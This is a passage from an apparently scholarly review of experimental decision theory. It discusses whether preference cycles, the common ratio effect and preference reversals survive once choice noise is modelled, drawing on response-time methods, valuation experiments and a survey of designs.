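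Their stronger objection concerns the true-and-error model itself. The model also implies independent answers if a person has one fixed pattern, and it can fit any data if her preferences can change at any moment. Birnbaum avoids this by allowing changes only between blocks, but the participant does not know where a block begins or ends. In the experiment by Regenwetter and colleagues, some pairs appeared a second time before others had appeared once, so any division into blocks would be arbitrary.

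Birnbaum replied that a single fixed pattern is only a special case of the model. If a person truly prefers B in 63% of blocks and errs 11% of the time, she will choose B in 60% of her answers. Independence predicts that she will choose B both times in 36% of blocks, whereas the model predicts 50%. He also showed with made-up data that the model can fail when each question appears twice in a block. It failed for three of the 22 students and for two of Butler and Pogrebna's triples.

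The evidence against independence is strong in Birnbaum's experiment and less clear in the data from Regenwetter and colleagues. A test of proportions can miss cycles when preferences change, so ruling out cycles requires looking at whole response patterns.

### When the model gives the wrong answer

The assumption that preferences stay fixed within a block can determine the result. The person described earlier, who draws one of three transitive rankings before every choice, picks x over y, y over z and z over x two-thirds of the time each, and her answers are independent. Someone who truly holds the cycle and errs a third of the time gives answers with the same probabilities. A true-and-error model would therefore classify both as having cyclic preferences. Birnbaum cites simulations in which the model correctly identified whether preferences were transitive even though they changed within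 a session, but no amount of data from these questions could distinguish these two people.

This is unlikely to explain the seven students with significant cycles, because their estimated error rates were 15% or lower on every question. The assumption is harder to defend for people who switch often, and it also makes the model count deliberate switching within a block as error.

The model also assumes that errors are independent, so it counts a repeated misreading or a remembered wrong answer as a true preference. Suppose the transitive chooser with an error rate of 0.113 automatically repeats a fifth of her errors when choosing between x and z. She will then give the same cycle twice about 2.0% of the time instead of 0.8%. Repeated errors could explain much of the 3% in the 2023 study, but they could hardly explain a student who gave the same cycle 71 times out of 72.

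## Using response times to separate preference from noise

A researcher cannot tell from answers alone whether someone has a real preference cycle or draws a new transitive ranking before every choice. Response times may help, because they indicate how strongly that person preferred the option they picked.

### Why speed is informative

When two options are close in value, people choose less consistently and take longer. Psychologists first found both effects in questions with a correct answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and later in matters of taste, such as favorite colors. *Improving Risky-Choice Predictions Using Response Times* (Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani) cites evidence that the same is true of choices between lotteries. Outside the laboratory, *Time is Knowledge* (Benkert, Liu and Netzer, 2024) cites a study in which journal editors took longer over papers near the borderline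 between acceptance and rejection.

The drift-diffusion model, a standard model in psychology, explains both effects. The chooser gathers noisy evidence about the options and picks one when the balance of evidence reaches that option's threshold. When the options are closer in value, the balance usually takes longer to reach a threshold, which leaves more time for noise to push it to the wrong one.

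### The response-time condition

Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2018), in *Time Will Tell*, turned these effects into a test of preference, and published the final version in 2021. They assume that a person who compares x with y experiences a difference in value, D, which varies from one occasion to the next. She picks x if D is positive and y if it is negative, and she answers faster the further D is from zero. They define her as preferring x if D is positive on average. The method then reveals a preference for x if

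p(x,y)F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x)F(y,x)(t) at every time t.

Here p(x,y) and p(y,x) are her probabilities of choosing x and y. F(x,y)(t) is the share of her x choices that take no longer than t, and F(y,x)(t) is the corresponding share of her y choices. Each side is therefore the probability that she picks that option within time t. She must have picked x at least as often as y by every time t. If she has also picked x more often than y by some time t, the preference is strict.

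Suppose two people each choose between x and y 20 times, and both pick x 12 times and y 8 times. The table shows how many of those choices they had made by each deadline.

| Deadline | First person: x | First person: y | Second person: x | Second person: y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 3 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 seconds | 7 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 seconds | 10 | 7 | 9 | 7 |
| 4 seconds | 12 | 8 | 12 | 8 |

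For the first person, a quarter of the x choices came within one second, so the left side of the condition is 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.15. The right side is 0.4 × 0.125 = 0.05. The condition also holds at the other deadlines, so these answers reveal a preference for x. For the second person, the condition fails at one second, where the left side is 0.05 and the right side is 0.20, and it fails again at two seconds.

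The first person chose y less often and more slowly than x, so those choices reflect small differences in value that cannot outweigh the differences in favor of x. The second person also chose y less often than x, but many of those choices were very fast. They could reflect large differences in favor of y, so the method cannot show which option this person prefers.

The proof follows the same reasoning. Because speed depends only on the size of D, each deadline t corresponds to some size s. Picking x within the deadline means that D is at least s, and picking y within it means that D is at most −s. The condition therefore requires that differences of at least any given size favor x at least as often as y. The average of D is

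∫ [Pr(D > s) − Pr(D < −s)] ds, over all s from 0 upward.

If the condition holds, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average cannot be negative. The proof does not require knowing the shape of the noise or how many seconds correspond to a given difference.

With enough data, the condition always holds if the noise is symmetric around its average, as in the usual logit and probit models, or if a drift-diffusion process generated the choices. If neither is true, the condition may fail even for a person with a clear preference.

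### Preference by mean or by majority

Defining preference by the average of D can contradict what a person usually chooses. In an example from *Time Will Tell*, someone chooses between a sure 1 and a 5% chance of 20. Her utility for an amount z is z^α, and before each choice she draws α uniformly at random between 0.4 and 1.4. She takes the sure 1 whenever α is below 1, which happens 60% of the time, so she prefers it by the majority definition. But she prefers the gamble by the mean definition, because its utility is so much higher when α is high that it exceeds the utility of the sure 1 by about 0.05 on average.

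The mean definition has a weakness because utility has no natural unit. If we rescale her utility so that a prize of 20 is always worth 1, her choices stay the same, but the average difference now favors the sure amount by about 0.05. Response times can settle the matter only if we know which of these differences her speed depends on.

The two definitions never conflict when the condition holds. By a late enough deadline, she has given all her answers, so the condition requires her to pick x at least half the time. The method can therefore confirm that she prefers the option she chose more often, or leave her preference undecided, but it cannot show that she prefers the other option.

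### From pairs to cycles

In the 2018 version of the theory, every option has a utility, and the average of D is the difference between two utilities. Around any cycle these differences add up to zero:

(u(x) − u(y)) + (u(y) − u(z)) + (u(z) − u(x)) = 0.

With transitive preferences, the utility differences u(x) − u(y), u(y) − u(z) and u(z) − u(x) add up to zero. They cannot all be positive, so a person with such preferences cannot strictly prefer x to y, y to z and z to x on average. In *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues replace the utility difference with a strength of preference v(x,y), which can be any number for each pair as long as v(y,x) = −v(x,y). The proof of the response-time condition still works, but the strengths no longer have to add up to zero around a cycle. If the condition reveals a preference on every pair in a cycle, and at least one of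 these preferences is strict, Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call the result a revealed transitivity violation.

This solves a problem that the true-and-error model could not. Suppose the person from the earlier examples, who draws one of three transitive rankings before each choice, values her best option at 2, the middle one at 1 and the worst at 0. She picks x over y two-thirds of the time, but the two options then differ in value by only 1. When she picks y, they differ by 2, so she answers faster. The condition therefore fails at short deadlines, and the method does not misclassify her changing rankings as a cycle.

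### Results from two experiments

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues applied the method to two earlier experiments on transitivity. In Davis-Stober, Brown and Cavagnaro (2015), 60 people chose between lotteries from two sets of five. They faced each of 20 pairs 12 times in each of four conditions, which varied the display and the time limit. In Kalenscher and colleagues (2010), 30 people in a brain scanner answered each of ten pairs 20 times, with a four-second limit.

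| Average per participant | 2015 experiment | 2010 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Possible cycles that violate weak stochastic transitivity | 20.6% | 15.4% |
| Share of these violations in which every choice was fast | 54% | 90% |
| Choices for which the method reveals a preference | 57% | 77% |
| Possible cycles with a revealed preference on every pair | 21% | 54% |
| Share of these that are revealed transitivity violations | 19.2% | 13.8% |
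| Violations of weak stochastic transitivity that the method confirms | 19.2% | 39.6% |

The second row comes from a rough preliminary check. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues called a pair fast if a person's average response time on it was below their median across all decisions. They argue that noise should produce cycles with at least one slow choice, so cycles made up entirely of fast choices are hard to attribute to noise.

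The 90% is puzzling, however. If half of the ten pairs were fast, those five pairs could form at most 3 of the 37 possible cycles among five lotteries, or 8%. Yet violations with only fast choices made up 14% of all possible cycles. For many participants, more than half of the pairs must have counted as fast, perhaps because the median also covered filler questions. If so, we can learn little from the "fast" label about how response times differed among these pairs.

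The full method gives lower figures. Multiplying the averages suggests that revealed violations made up about 4% of all possible cycles in the 2015 experiment and 6% to 7% in the 2010 one. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues treat these as lower bounds because some of the undecided cycles may also be real violations.

In a typical cycle, people accept small trade-offs one at a time but reject them combined. The most common cycle in the 2015 experiment involved three lotteries: a 9/24 chance of $22.89, a 10/24 chance of $21.62 and an 11/24 chance of $20.35. People preferred the second lottery to the first and the third to the second, each time giving up $1.27 of the prize for an extra 1/24 chance of winning. But they preferred the first lottery, with its larger prize, to the third. Of the 48 cases in which the method revealed all three preferences, 28 showed this cycle. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues report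 counts for the experiment's ten most common cycles, and all are multiples of four, which suggests that they counted each person once per condition. The 28 cases may therefore come from only seven people.

In the 2010 experiment, a common cycle ran the other way. People started with a 38% chance of $425 and accepted a slightly lower chance of a slightly larger prize three times, ending with a 29% chance of $500. They then preferred the original lottery to that one. Tversky's theory that people ignore small differences in probability explains this cycle. Explaining the 2015 cycle in the same way would require people to ignore small differences in the prize instead.

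### Can noise explain the revealed cycles?

Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' assumptions exclude some plausible kinds of noise, so a revealed cycle rules out only the models with transitive preferences and noise that satisfy those assumptions. They write more broadly that no model with transitive preferences and noise can explain a revealed cycle, and that their approach settles the debate.

One assumption is that the noise in value averages zero. Suppose a person ranks x above z but misreads the question in a way that makes her choose z 70% of the time. If she takes equally long over both answers, the condition implies that she prefers z. The method therefore treats a systematic mistake as a preference, as the true-and-error model does.

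The method also assumes that the difference in value alone determines how long an answer takes. Suppose the person with three rankings takes 2 seconds on average to answer when the difference is 1 and 1.6 seconds when it is 2, but individual times vary for unrelated reasons. If the times follow an exponential distribution, she picks x within one second 26% of the time and y only 15%. The condition holds at every deadline on all three pairs, so the method finds a cycle although every ranking she uses is transitive.

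*Time Will Tell* proves that independent variation in response times cannot make the condition fail if it would otherwise hold, but the example shows that it can make the condition hold when it would otherwise fail. Exponential times are unusually variable, but even with less variable times, the condition may fail by too little to detect in 20 repetitions. A revealed cycle therefore does not rule out transitive preferences that change, unless the independent variation in response times is small.

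### Differences in speed between options

The method compares two answers to the same question, so a badly worded or complicated pair causes no problem if it slows both answers equally. But one option may be quicker to choose for reasons unrelated to value. For example, a person may pick the larger prize on impulse and the safer lottery only after some calculation.

Benkert and colleagues, who include one of the method's inventors, show how to adjust for this. If an x choice takes t seconds, let m(t) be the time that a y choice takes when the difference in value is equally large. The condition becomes

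p(x,y)F(x,y)(t) ≥ p(y,x)F(y,x)(m(t)) at every time t.

If y choices take a second longer than equally strong x choices, we must compare x choices made within one second with y choices made within two. By those times, the first person in the table of 20 choices had picked x three times and y four times, so the answers no longer reveal a preference for x. When the size of the difference is unknown, Benkert and colleagues recommend trying several adjustments and inferring a preference only if the condition holds under all of them. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues did not run this check for the cycles.

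Practice could also distort the comparison, because people answer faster as a session goes on. Someone who mostly picked y early and x late would have slow y choices and fast x choices even if her preferences had not become stronger. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues found similar shares of cycles when they analyzed the first and second halves of the sessions separately, which suggests that practice is not the main cause.

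Response times seem to contain information about preferences in these experiments. Alós-Ferrer and Garagnani used them to predict choices between lotteries left out of the estimation. If someone chose one lottery over a reference lottery quickly, and another over the same reference slowly, they predicted that she would prefer the first to the second. They predicted 76% of choices correctly in the 2015 data and 72% in the 2010 data, compared with at most 60% and 59% for standard methods. However, their predictions assume transitive preferences and symmetric noise, so their success supports the link between response speed and strength of preference but not the existence of cycles.

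### Too few repetitions

The proof applies to a person's true probabilities, but researchers have to estimate them from 12 or 20 answers. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues smooth the observed response times and check whether one side of the condition stays above the other. They do not test whether the gap could be due to chance.

Chance can easily produce such a gap. Suppose that a person is indifferent between two lotteries and that her speed does not depend on which one she picks. If we sort her answers from fastest to slowest, they are like a series of coin flips. The method reveals a preference whenever one side is never behind during the series. Without smoothing, the probability of this for an even number of repetitions n is

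2 × C(n, n/2) / 2ⁿ,

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the n answers. This is 45% for 12 repetitions, 35% for 20 and still 23% for 48.

If the person is indifferent among all the lotteries, each of these false preferences is equally likely to point either way. A quarter of the triples with three revealed preferences will then form a cycle, as will an eighth of the loops with four lotteries and a sixteenth of those with five. The average over all 37 loops among five lotteries is 14%. The reported shares of 19.2% and 13.8% are therefore not clear evidence of real cycles on their own.

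The method revealed far more preferences in the 2010 experiment (77%) than chance would produce, so the participants were not all indifferent. But false preferences on a few close pairs would be enough to create some cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues' example of a genuine cycle comes from a participant in that experiment who made the three choices in the cycle 65%, 90% and 60% of the time. The 60% is 12 out of 20 answers, and someone who was indifferent would choose that option at least 12 times about a quarter of the time.

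Alós-Ferrer and colleagues also found that cycles were about as common among the loops with fully revealed preferences as among all loops. They suggest that the undecided cycles may therefore be real too. But the two rates would also be similar if people were indifferent and the method picked out pairs by chance.

Other analyses of the 2010 data support real cycles for some people. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite one in which intransitive models best described 7 of the 30 participants, and another in which such a model fitted 14 of them well. Some of the revealed cycles are therefore probably real, but the response times do not show how many. Simulating transitive choosers with the same number of repetitions and realistic response times would give a better benchmark than zero.

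### Pairs with unanimous answers

The theory assumes that a person picks each option at least some of the time. If she always picks x, she has no response times for y, so the right side of the condition is zero and the condition holds automatically. The conclusion then depends only on her choices. Twelve identical answers also don't prove that she would never pick y. If she would pick y 3% of the time, she has a 69% chance of never picking it in 12 repetitions, and those rare choices could in principle reflect very large differences in value.

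Leaving out pairs that a person always answers the same way would be worse, because it would remove the clearest preferences. A person with a stable cycle who errs on 5% of choices will answer a given pair the same way 12 times in a row in 54% of cases. Each of the three pairs in the cycle will contain at least one error in only 10% of cases, so the method would miss most of the strongest cycles. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues explain how they estimate response times when a person picks an option only once, but not how they handle an option the person never picks.

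## Testing the common ratio effect when choices are noisy

Noise can look like a violation in tests of the independence axiom, just as it can in tests of transitivity. In the common ratio effect, many people choose a sure 16 over an 80% chance of 21, but switch to the riskier option when both winning probabilities are divided by four. In this section, the sure pair is the choice that includes the sure 16, the scaled pair is the choice with the reduced probabilities, and r is the factor that multiplies the probabilities (here one quarter).

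Under expected utility, scaling down the probabilities cannot reverse a person's preference, but it can make her act on it less reliably. Three groups of researchers have recently tried to separate real reversals from this loss of reliability, and they disagree about the result.

### How noise creates the effect

Suppose someone follows expected utility, and the safer option in the sure pair is worth 2 more units of utility to her than the riskier one. With logit noise (λ = 1), she takes the safer option 88% of the time. Scaling the probabilities by r = 0.25 shrinks the difference to 0.5, so she takes the safer option in the scaled pair only 62% of the time. If her errors are independent, she shows the common ratio effect with probability 0.88 × 0.38, or about 33%, and the reverse pattern with probability 0.12 × 0.62, or about 7%. The effect is therefore about 4.5 times as common as its reverse,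 even though she prefers the safer option in both pairs.

For any utility difference d, this kind of noise makes the effect exp((1 − r)d) times as common as its reverse. If she prefers the riskier option, d is negative and the reverse pattern is the more common one. Other kinds of noise produce no imbalance:

| Chooser | Safer option in the sure pair | Safer option in the scaled pair | Shows the effect | Shows the reverse |
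|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit noise, prefers the safer option by 2 | 88% | 62% | 33% | 7% |
| Logit noise, prefers the riskier option by 2 | 12% | 38% | 7% | 33% |
| Constant tremble of 12%, prefers the safer option | 88% | 88% | 11% | 11% |
| Random expected utility, draws favor the safer option 88% of the time | 88% | 88% | 11% | 11% |

As explained earlier, scaling leaves the choice probability unchanged under a constant tremble or random expected utility.

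Loomes (2005) had already argued in *Modelling the Stochastic Component of Behaviour in Experiments* that the nature of the noise may be crucial to interpreting such data. Researchers traditionally compare the number of people who show the effect with the number who show its reverse. Among 100 people like the one in the top row, they should expect about 33 to show the effect and about 7 to show its reverse, a highly significant difference.

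The usual choice of lotteries makes it more likely that noise will be mistaken for the effect. Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that people who prefer the gamble to the sure option cannot show the effect, so experimenters pick amounts at which most people take the sure option. At those amounts, however, logit noise produces the same pattern as the effect.

### Asking for values instead of choices

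McGranaghan and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by asking people to state values. In the sure pair, a person names the sure amount she finds as good as, say, an 80% chance of $30. In the scaled pair with r = 0.25, she names the amount that makes a 25% chance of getting it as good as a 20% chance of $30. Under expected utility, the two amounts are equal. Someone with a real common ratio preference will name a higher amount in the scaled pair, because she is more willing to take the risk there.

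Noise can spread out a person's stated valuations without changing their average. Suppose she truly values the gamble at $20, and her stated amounts vary evenly within $2 of that in the sure pair and within $8 in the scaled pair. If the safer option pays $23, she will choose it every time in the sure pair but only 69% of the time in the scaled pair. If it pays $17, she will never choose it in the sure pair but will choose it 31% of the time in the scaled pair. Her choices therefore show the common ratio effect at $23 and its reverse at $17, even though her average valuation is $20 in both pairs.

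The experiment had 900 online participants. Each worked with one value of r (0.2, 0.4 or 0.6) and valued gambles with a 10%, 20%, 50%, 80% or 90% chance of winning. In half of the questions they named the safer amount, and in the other half they named the prize that would make the gamble as good as a fixed safer amount. McGranaghan and colleagues compared how many people's answers moved in each direction. Counting only differences that were significant at the 5% level, the 30 comparisons came out as follows:

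| What people named | In the direction of the effect | No significant difference | In the reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The safer amount | 1 | 8 | 6 |
| The gamble's prize | 4 | 6 | 5 |

McGranaghan and colleagues concluded that there was no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. This is a fair description of the results as a whole, but they varied across the range. Four of the five significant results in the direction of the effect came from the lowest r, and all five came from gambles with at least a 50% chance of winning. With an 80% chance and r = 0.2, which is close to the lotteries used in most earlier experiments, people on average needed an 80% chance of $36.54 to match a sure $24, but only a 16% chance of $32.22 to match a 20% chance of $24.

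Even so, the differences were much smaller than prospect theory predicts. The theory holds that people typically overweight small probabilities and underweight large ones. After fitting it to the valuations in the sure pairs, McGranaghan and colleagues predicted that the safer amounts would be $3.15 to $8.63 higher in the scaled pairs. The actual amounts were between $2.05 lower and $1.00 higher.

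The same participants then made ordinary choices, and the effect often appeared. For an 80% chance of $30 and r = 0.4, the valuations had shown no clear preference: 127 people named a higher safer amount in the scaled pair, 135 named a lower one, and the rest named the same amount. Here is how often people chose the safer option when it paid different amounts:

| Safer amount | Chose it in the sure pair | Chose it in the scaled pair |
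|---|---|---|
| $8 | 19% | 4% |
| $12 | 25% | 19% |
| $16 | 37% | 23% |
| $20 | 72% | 39% |

The drop is largest at $20, the only amount that most people preferred to the gamble, and this fits the noise explanation. But noise cannot easily explain the drop at $8. At least nine in ten people valued the gamble above $8, so errors should have made the safer option more popular in the scaled pair. Instead, 15 of 79 people took the sure $8, but only 3 took the 40% chance of $8.

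The pattern also appears in other gambles. In the choices that followed questions about the safer amount, the share choosing the safer option fell in 23 of the 24 comparisons with an 80% or 90% chance of winning. With lower chances, the results were mixed, and all five significant ones showed the reverse effect. McGranaghan and colleagues acknowledge that their data are inconsistent with expected utility plus independent, identically distributed noise. Noise can create a common ratio effect, but it probably does not explain all of the effect in their choice data.

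### Objections to the valuation tests

Valuation tests also depend on assumptions about noise. The simplest test compares average valuations, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid show that risk aversion can bias it. Suppose someone with square-root utility values an 80% chance of 25. The gamble's expected utility is 0.8 × 5 = 4, so it is worth a sure 16 to her. If noise adds or subtracts 0.25 units of utility in the sure pair, she will name 18.06 or 14.06, which average 16.06. In the scaled pair with r = 0.25, the same noise is four times as large relative to the utilities she is comparing, so she will name 25 or 9, which average 17. The averages differ even though her preferences obey expected utility.

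Echenique and Tserenjigmid prove that if the gamble's chance of winning is above one half, some combination of risk aversion and symmetric noise can produce any two positive averages. But their proof lets the relative amount of noise in the two pairs vary freely. McGranaghan and colleagues had shown that with equal noise in utility and a risk-averse chooser, as in the example, the bias always favors finding a common ratio preference. This bias therefore cannot explain why they found so little sign of that preference.

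Comparing how many answers move in each direction avoids the distortion from averaging, but the result can be misleading if a person's errors in the two valuations are related. Suppose each error is −1, 0 or +1 with equal probability. If −1 in the sure pair always occurs with 0 in the scaled pair, 0 with +1, and +1 with −1, the scaled valuation will be higher two-thirds of the time, even though each error is symmetric on its own and the person has no common ratio preference. Such a relationship would be odd, and simpler ones don't bias the test, but one person's valuations in the same session are unlikely to be completely independent.

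Alós-Ferrer and colleagues doubt that noise in valuations is symmetric. They note that if noise in choices is symmetric, the response-time condition must reveal a preference, but it did not in 10.5% of cases in their experiment and failed more often in other data. This is weak evidence, because with so few repetitions the condition will often fail by chance even when the noise is symmetric. It also concerns noise in choices, which may differ from noise in valuations.

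### A wider range of lotteries

McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences*, ran a larger valuation experiment with 2,102 participants and 20 combinations of r and the gamble's chance of winning. This time they found a common ratio preference. It was stronger at smaller values of r and disappeared at the two largest. In the lotteries most similar to the classic ones, people's preferences matched the conventional account.

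The experiment also included mixtures of a sure amount and a gamble. For example, a person might choose between a sure $27 and a 90% chance of $35, and then between a sure $27 and a lottery that pays $27 with probability 90%, $35 with probability 9%, and nothing otherwise. This lottery gives a 90% chance of the sure amount and a 10% chance of playing the gamble. Under expected utility, the mixture's value lies between the values of the sure amount and the gamble, so anyone who prefers the sure amount to the gamble should also prefer the sure amount to the mixture. McGranaghan and colleagues found that people liked such mixtures across much of the range.

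Removing the shared 90% chance of $27 from both options in the mixture question leaves a choice between a 10% chance of $27 and a 9% chance of $35. In the common consequence effect, which Maurice Allais described in 1953 along with the common ratio effect, removing the shared chance makes people more willing to take the risk. It often made these participants less willing, particularly when the gamble had a low chance of winning. None of the leading alternatives to expected utility that McGranaghan and colleagues examined predicts this reversal together with a common ratio preference and a preference for mixtures. A common ratio preference therefore does not by itself confirm prospect theory.

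People also differed a great deal. The most common combination of the three preferences accounted for only 15% of observations. Because participants had valued some lotteries more than once, McGranaghan and colleagues could separate lasting differences from noise, and estimated that each accounted for roughly half of the variation. They then checked the results using choices with amounts selected so that the upward and downward biases from noise would roughly cancel. These choices led to the same overall conclusions, but with less precise estimates.

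### The majority test

Echenique and Tserenjigmid would still use choices but require a bigger change. Under their test, people show a common ratio effect only if they choose the safer option at least half the time in the sure pair and the riskier option at least half the time in the scaled pair, with a strict majority in at least one of them. In the example with logit noise, the drop from 88% to 62% does not count, because the chooser still picks the safer option more than half the time in the scaled pair.

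The test works for one person because scaling shrinks a utility difference without changing its sign. If her errors depend on that difference and she always chooses the better option more than half the time, she will choose the same option more often in both pairs, even if one pair is noisier than the other. Under random expected utility, the two choice probabilities are equal, so they cannot fall on opposite sides of one half.

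The main source of data is a survey by Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*. They collected 14,909 observations from 39 articles, covering 143 experimental designs. Many of the original experiments had a different purpose, such as comparing groups with individuals, which should limit the tendency to publish only positive results. How common the effect looks depends heavily on the criterion:

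| Criterion | Effect | Reverse |
|---|---|---|
| The safer option's share falls (or rises) after scaling | 79% | At most 21% |
| One reversal is significantly more common than the other | 59% | 10% |
| The majority switches | 41% | 7% |

Echenique and Tserenjigmid give the figure for the loosest criterion as 79% in one place and 78% in another. The 59% comes from Blavatskyy and colleagues. Their test assumes that the two reversals would be equally common without a real violation, so logit noise can bias it too. The 41% avoids that problem but does not account for sampling error, because a design counts even if the majority switches by a single answer.

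In the 2024 choice data from McGranaghan and colleagues, the majority test finds the common ratio effect in 10% of designs and its reverse in another 10%. Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that this is unsurprising for such a wide range of lotteries, because even people who follow prospect theory seldom switch their choice when the lotteries are arbitrary. They simulated a prospect theory chooser on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities, and the effect appeared in only 383 (10.5%). In all 383, the sure amount was within 20% of the gamble's average payoff. But the simulated chooser never showed the reverse effect, so the argument explains why the effect is rare but not why its reverse appears in 10% of designs.

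In 10,000 simulated experiments with a noisy prospect-theory chooser, the majority test correctly rejected expected utility 9,727 times. The test that allows for arbitrary noise rejected it only 3 times. McGranaghan and colleagues had used this second test to show how little can be concluded from choices alone.

The effect is more common for small r in the survey as well. Blavatskyy and colleagues estimate that lowering r by 0.1 raises the share of people who show the pattern by about 5 percentage points. They also found the pattern more often when experimenters described the lotteries as simple probabilities, not as compound lotteries or frequencies, and when the safer option's prize was close to the gamble's. A smaller r would also make errors in the scaled pair more common, so the influence of r does not settle the dispute.

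### When a majority of the group misleads

Most of the surveyed studies asked each person each question once, so the majority is a majority of people rather than of one person's repeated choices. As with transitivity, pooling people's choices can then produce a violation even when no individual has one. The following example is original to this report. In it, everyone follows expected utility with logit noise, and r is 0.25.

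| Part of the group | Utility advantage of the safer option | Chooses it in the sure pair | Chooses it in the scaled pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +2 | 88% | 62% |
| 40% | −5 | 1% | 22% |
| Everyone | | 53% | 46% |

The majority switches from the safer option to the riskier one, so the group fails the majority test, even though each person would pass if she answered the questions many times. People who prefer the safer option prefer it only mildly, so scaling down the probabilities makes many of their choices switch to the gamble. The others prefer the gamble strongly enough that fewer choices switch the other way.

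McGranaghan and colleagues give a more extreme case in which the safer option's share falls from two-thirds to one-third. Two-thirds of the group prefer the safer option, choose it without error in the sure pair, and pick at random in the scaled pair, while everyone else always takes the gamble. If each person errs less than half the time, and more often in the scaled pair, scaling can at most halve the safer option's share, as it does here.

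Because of this limit, large reversals are more informative than small ones. In Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 demonstration, the safer option's share fell from 80% to 35%, slightly below the 40% minimum possible with this kind of noise. Across the 143 designs, the share fell on average only from 67% to 48%, which a mixture of noisy expected-utility choosers could produce. The 41% is therefore good evidence that majorities often switch, but not that 41% of the designs revealed a violation of expected utility.

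### The Zurich experiment

Repeating the questions removes the problem of pooling. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues asked 115 University of Zurich students 18 questions 11 times each, never the same question twice in a row. Three pairs of questions tested the common ratio effect. When the safer option was a sure prize, students chose it in most of their 11 answers in 84% of cases. This fell to 42% when the probabilities of both options were scaled down.

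They then applied the response-time condition described in the previous section, and used only students for whom it revealed a preference in both the sure and the scaled pair. The reported test statistics imply the following numbers of reversals:

| Sure pair | r | Majority of answers (115 students): effect / reverse | Response times: effect / reverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16, or 80% chance of 21 | 1/4 | 66 / 13 | 55 / 6 (of 94) |
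| 19, or 72% chance of 27 | 1/4 | 65 / 12 | 59 / 8 (of 95) |
| 11, or 85% chance of 14 | 1/5 | 52 / 13 | 45 / 9 (of 97) |

Chance can still affect a person's majority answer over eleven repetitions. The person in the first example, who takes the safer option 88% of the time in the original pair and 62% in the scaled pair, would have about a 20% chance of choosing the riskier option in most repetitions of the scaled pair. Any expected-utility chooser with logit noise would show the effect in her majority answers at most about 34% of the time for r = 1/4 and 36% for r = 1/5. A group of such people cannot exceed these limits, however much they differ. In Zurich, 57% of students showed the effect in the first two tests and 45% in the third.

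The limit is nearly the same for any symmetric noise in which small errors are more common than large ones. It is also about the same for a single answer as for 11, so it would hardly change if students remembered and repeated their answers. Even without the response times, these data are therefore strong evidence that many of the students really reversed their usual choice.

The response times strengthen the case somewhat. The condition revealed a preference in 89% of the pairs that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used to study the common ratio and common consequence effects. It can indicate a preference when people are indifferent, but such errors should produce the effect and its reverse about equally often. The effect was at least five times as common as its reverse. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues conclude that no model of noise could explain the reversals under expected utility. This goes too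 far for the reasons given earlier. For example, a systematic misreading of the scaled pair would also count as a preference.

### What the researchers still dispute

One disagreement is about which kind of noise a test of expected utility should assume. Echenique and Tserenjigmid favor random expected utility, under which any difference between the two choice probabilities is a violation. They use an example to illustrate their earlier objection that independent noise breaks the independence axiom. A person assigns a utility of 8 to $10 and 12 to $30, and her noise for each lottery is spread evenly between −1 and 1. She never chooses a sure $10 over a 90% chance of $30, but she chooses a 25% chance of $10 over a 22.5% chance of $30 about 21% of the time.

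Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept that Fechnerian noise is realistic, and agree with McGranaghan and colleagues that earlier choice data did not establish the effect. Even if random expected utility is the more natural extension of the axiom, it may not better describe how people err. A fair test should allow for both kinds of noise, as the majority test does when one person answers repeatedly.

The researchers also disagree about whether choices or valuations are the better guide to preferences. McGranaghan and colleagues trust valuations because noise distorts comparisons between choices. The other two groups argue that noise distorts valuations too, and Alós-Ferrer and colleagues add that stated values often differ systematically from choices. The choices of the people who took a sure $8 but not a 40% chance of $8 suggest that certainty is particularly attractive when people choose. In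 *Ranking Versus Choice in the Elicitation of Preferences*, people's rankings of lotteries also differed systematically from their choices between pairs. The common ratio effect seemed to be largely a product of pairwise choice, though other violations of expected utility remained in the rankings.

There is now less dispute about how general the effect is. The Zurich experiment used only gambles with a 72% to 85% chance of winning and an r of 1/4 or 1/5. These are close to the lotteries for which McGranaghan and colleagues found a common ratio preference in both valuation experiments, so the results do not contradict each other. According to McGranaghan and colleagues, 48 of the 143 designs in the survey used the same probabilities as Kahneman and Tversky (an 80% chance and r = 1/4). In those designs, the effect exceeded its reverse by 30 percentage points, compared with 19 in the others.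 The violation therefore looks real for the classic lotteries, but these experiments do not support treating it as a general feature of choice under risk.

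## Comparing choices with stated values

A researcher can find out which of two lotteries a person prefers by letting them choose one or by asking them to put a price on each. If the person has a stable ranking, both methods should give the same answer. In experiments, however, many people choose the safer lottery but put a higher price on the riskier one, a pattern known as preference reversal. Some psychologists and economists took this as evidence that people have no stable preferences, but random error can also produce some of these reversals.

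### The original experiments

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, built pairs of bets with nearly the same average payoff. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The riskier bet gave a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. People chose one bet from each pair and later priced every bet on its own, naming either the lowest price they would sell it for or the highest they would pay.

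| People and pairs | Price | Chose the safer bet | Priced the safer bet higher | Reversed after choosing the safer bet | Reversed after choosing the riskier bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 173 people, 6 pairs | Selling, imaginary | 51% | 12% | 83% | 6% |
| 66 people, 49 pairs | Buying, imaginary | 53% | 39% | 51% | 27% |
| 14 people, 6 pairs | Selling, real money | 57% | 30% | 56% | 11% |

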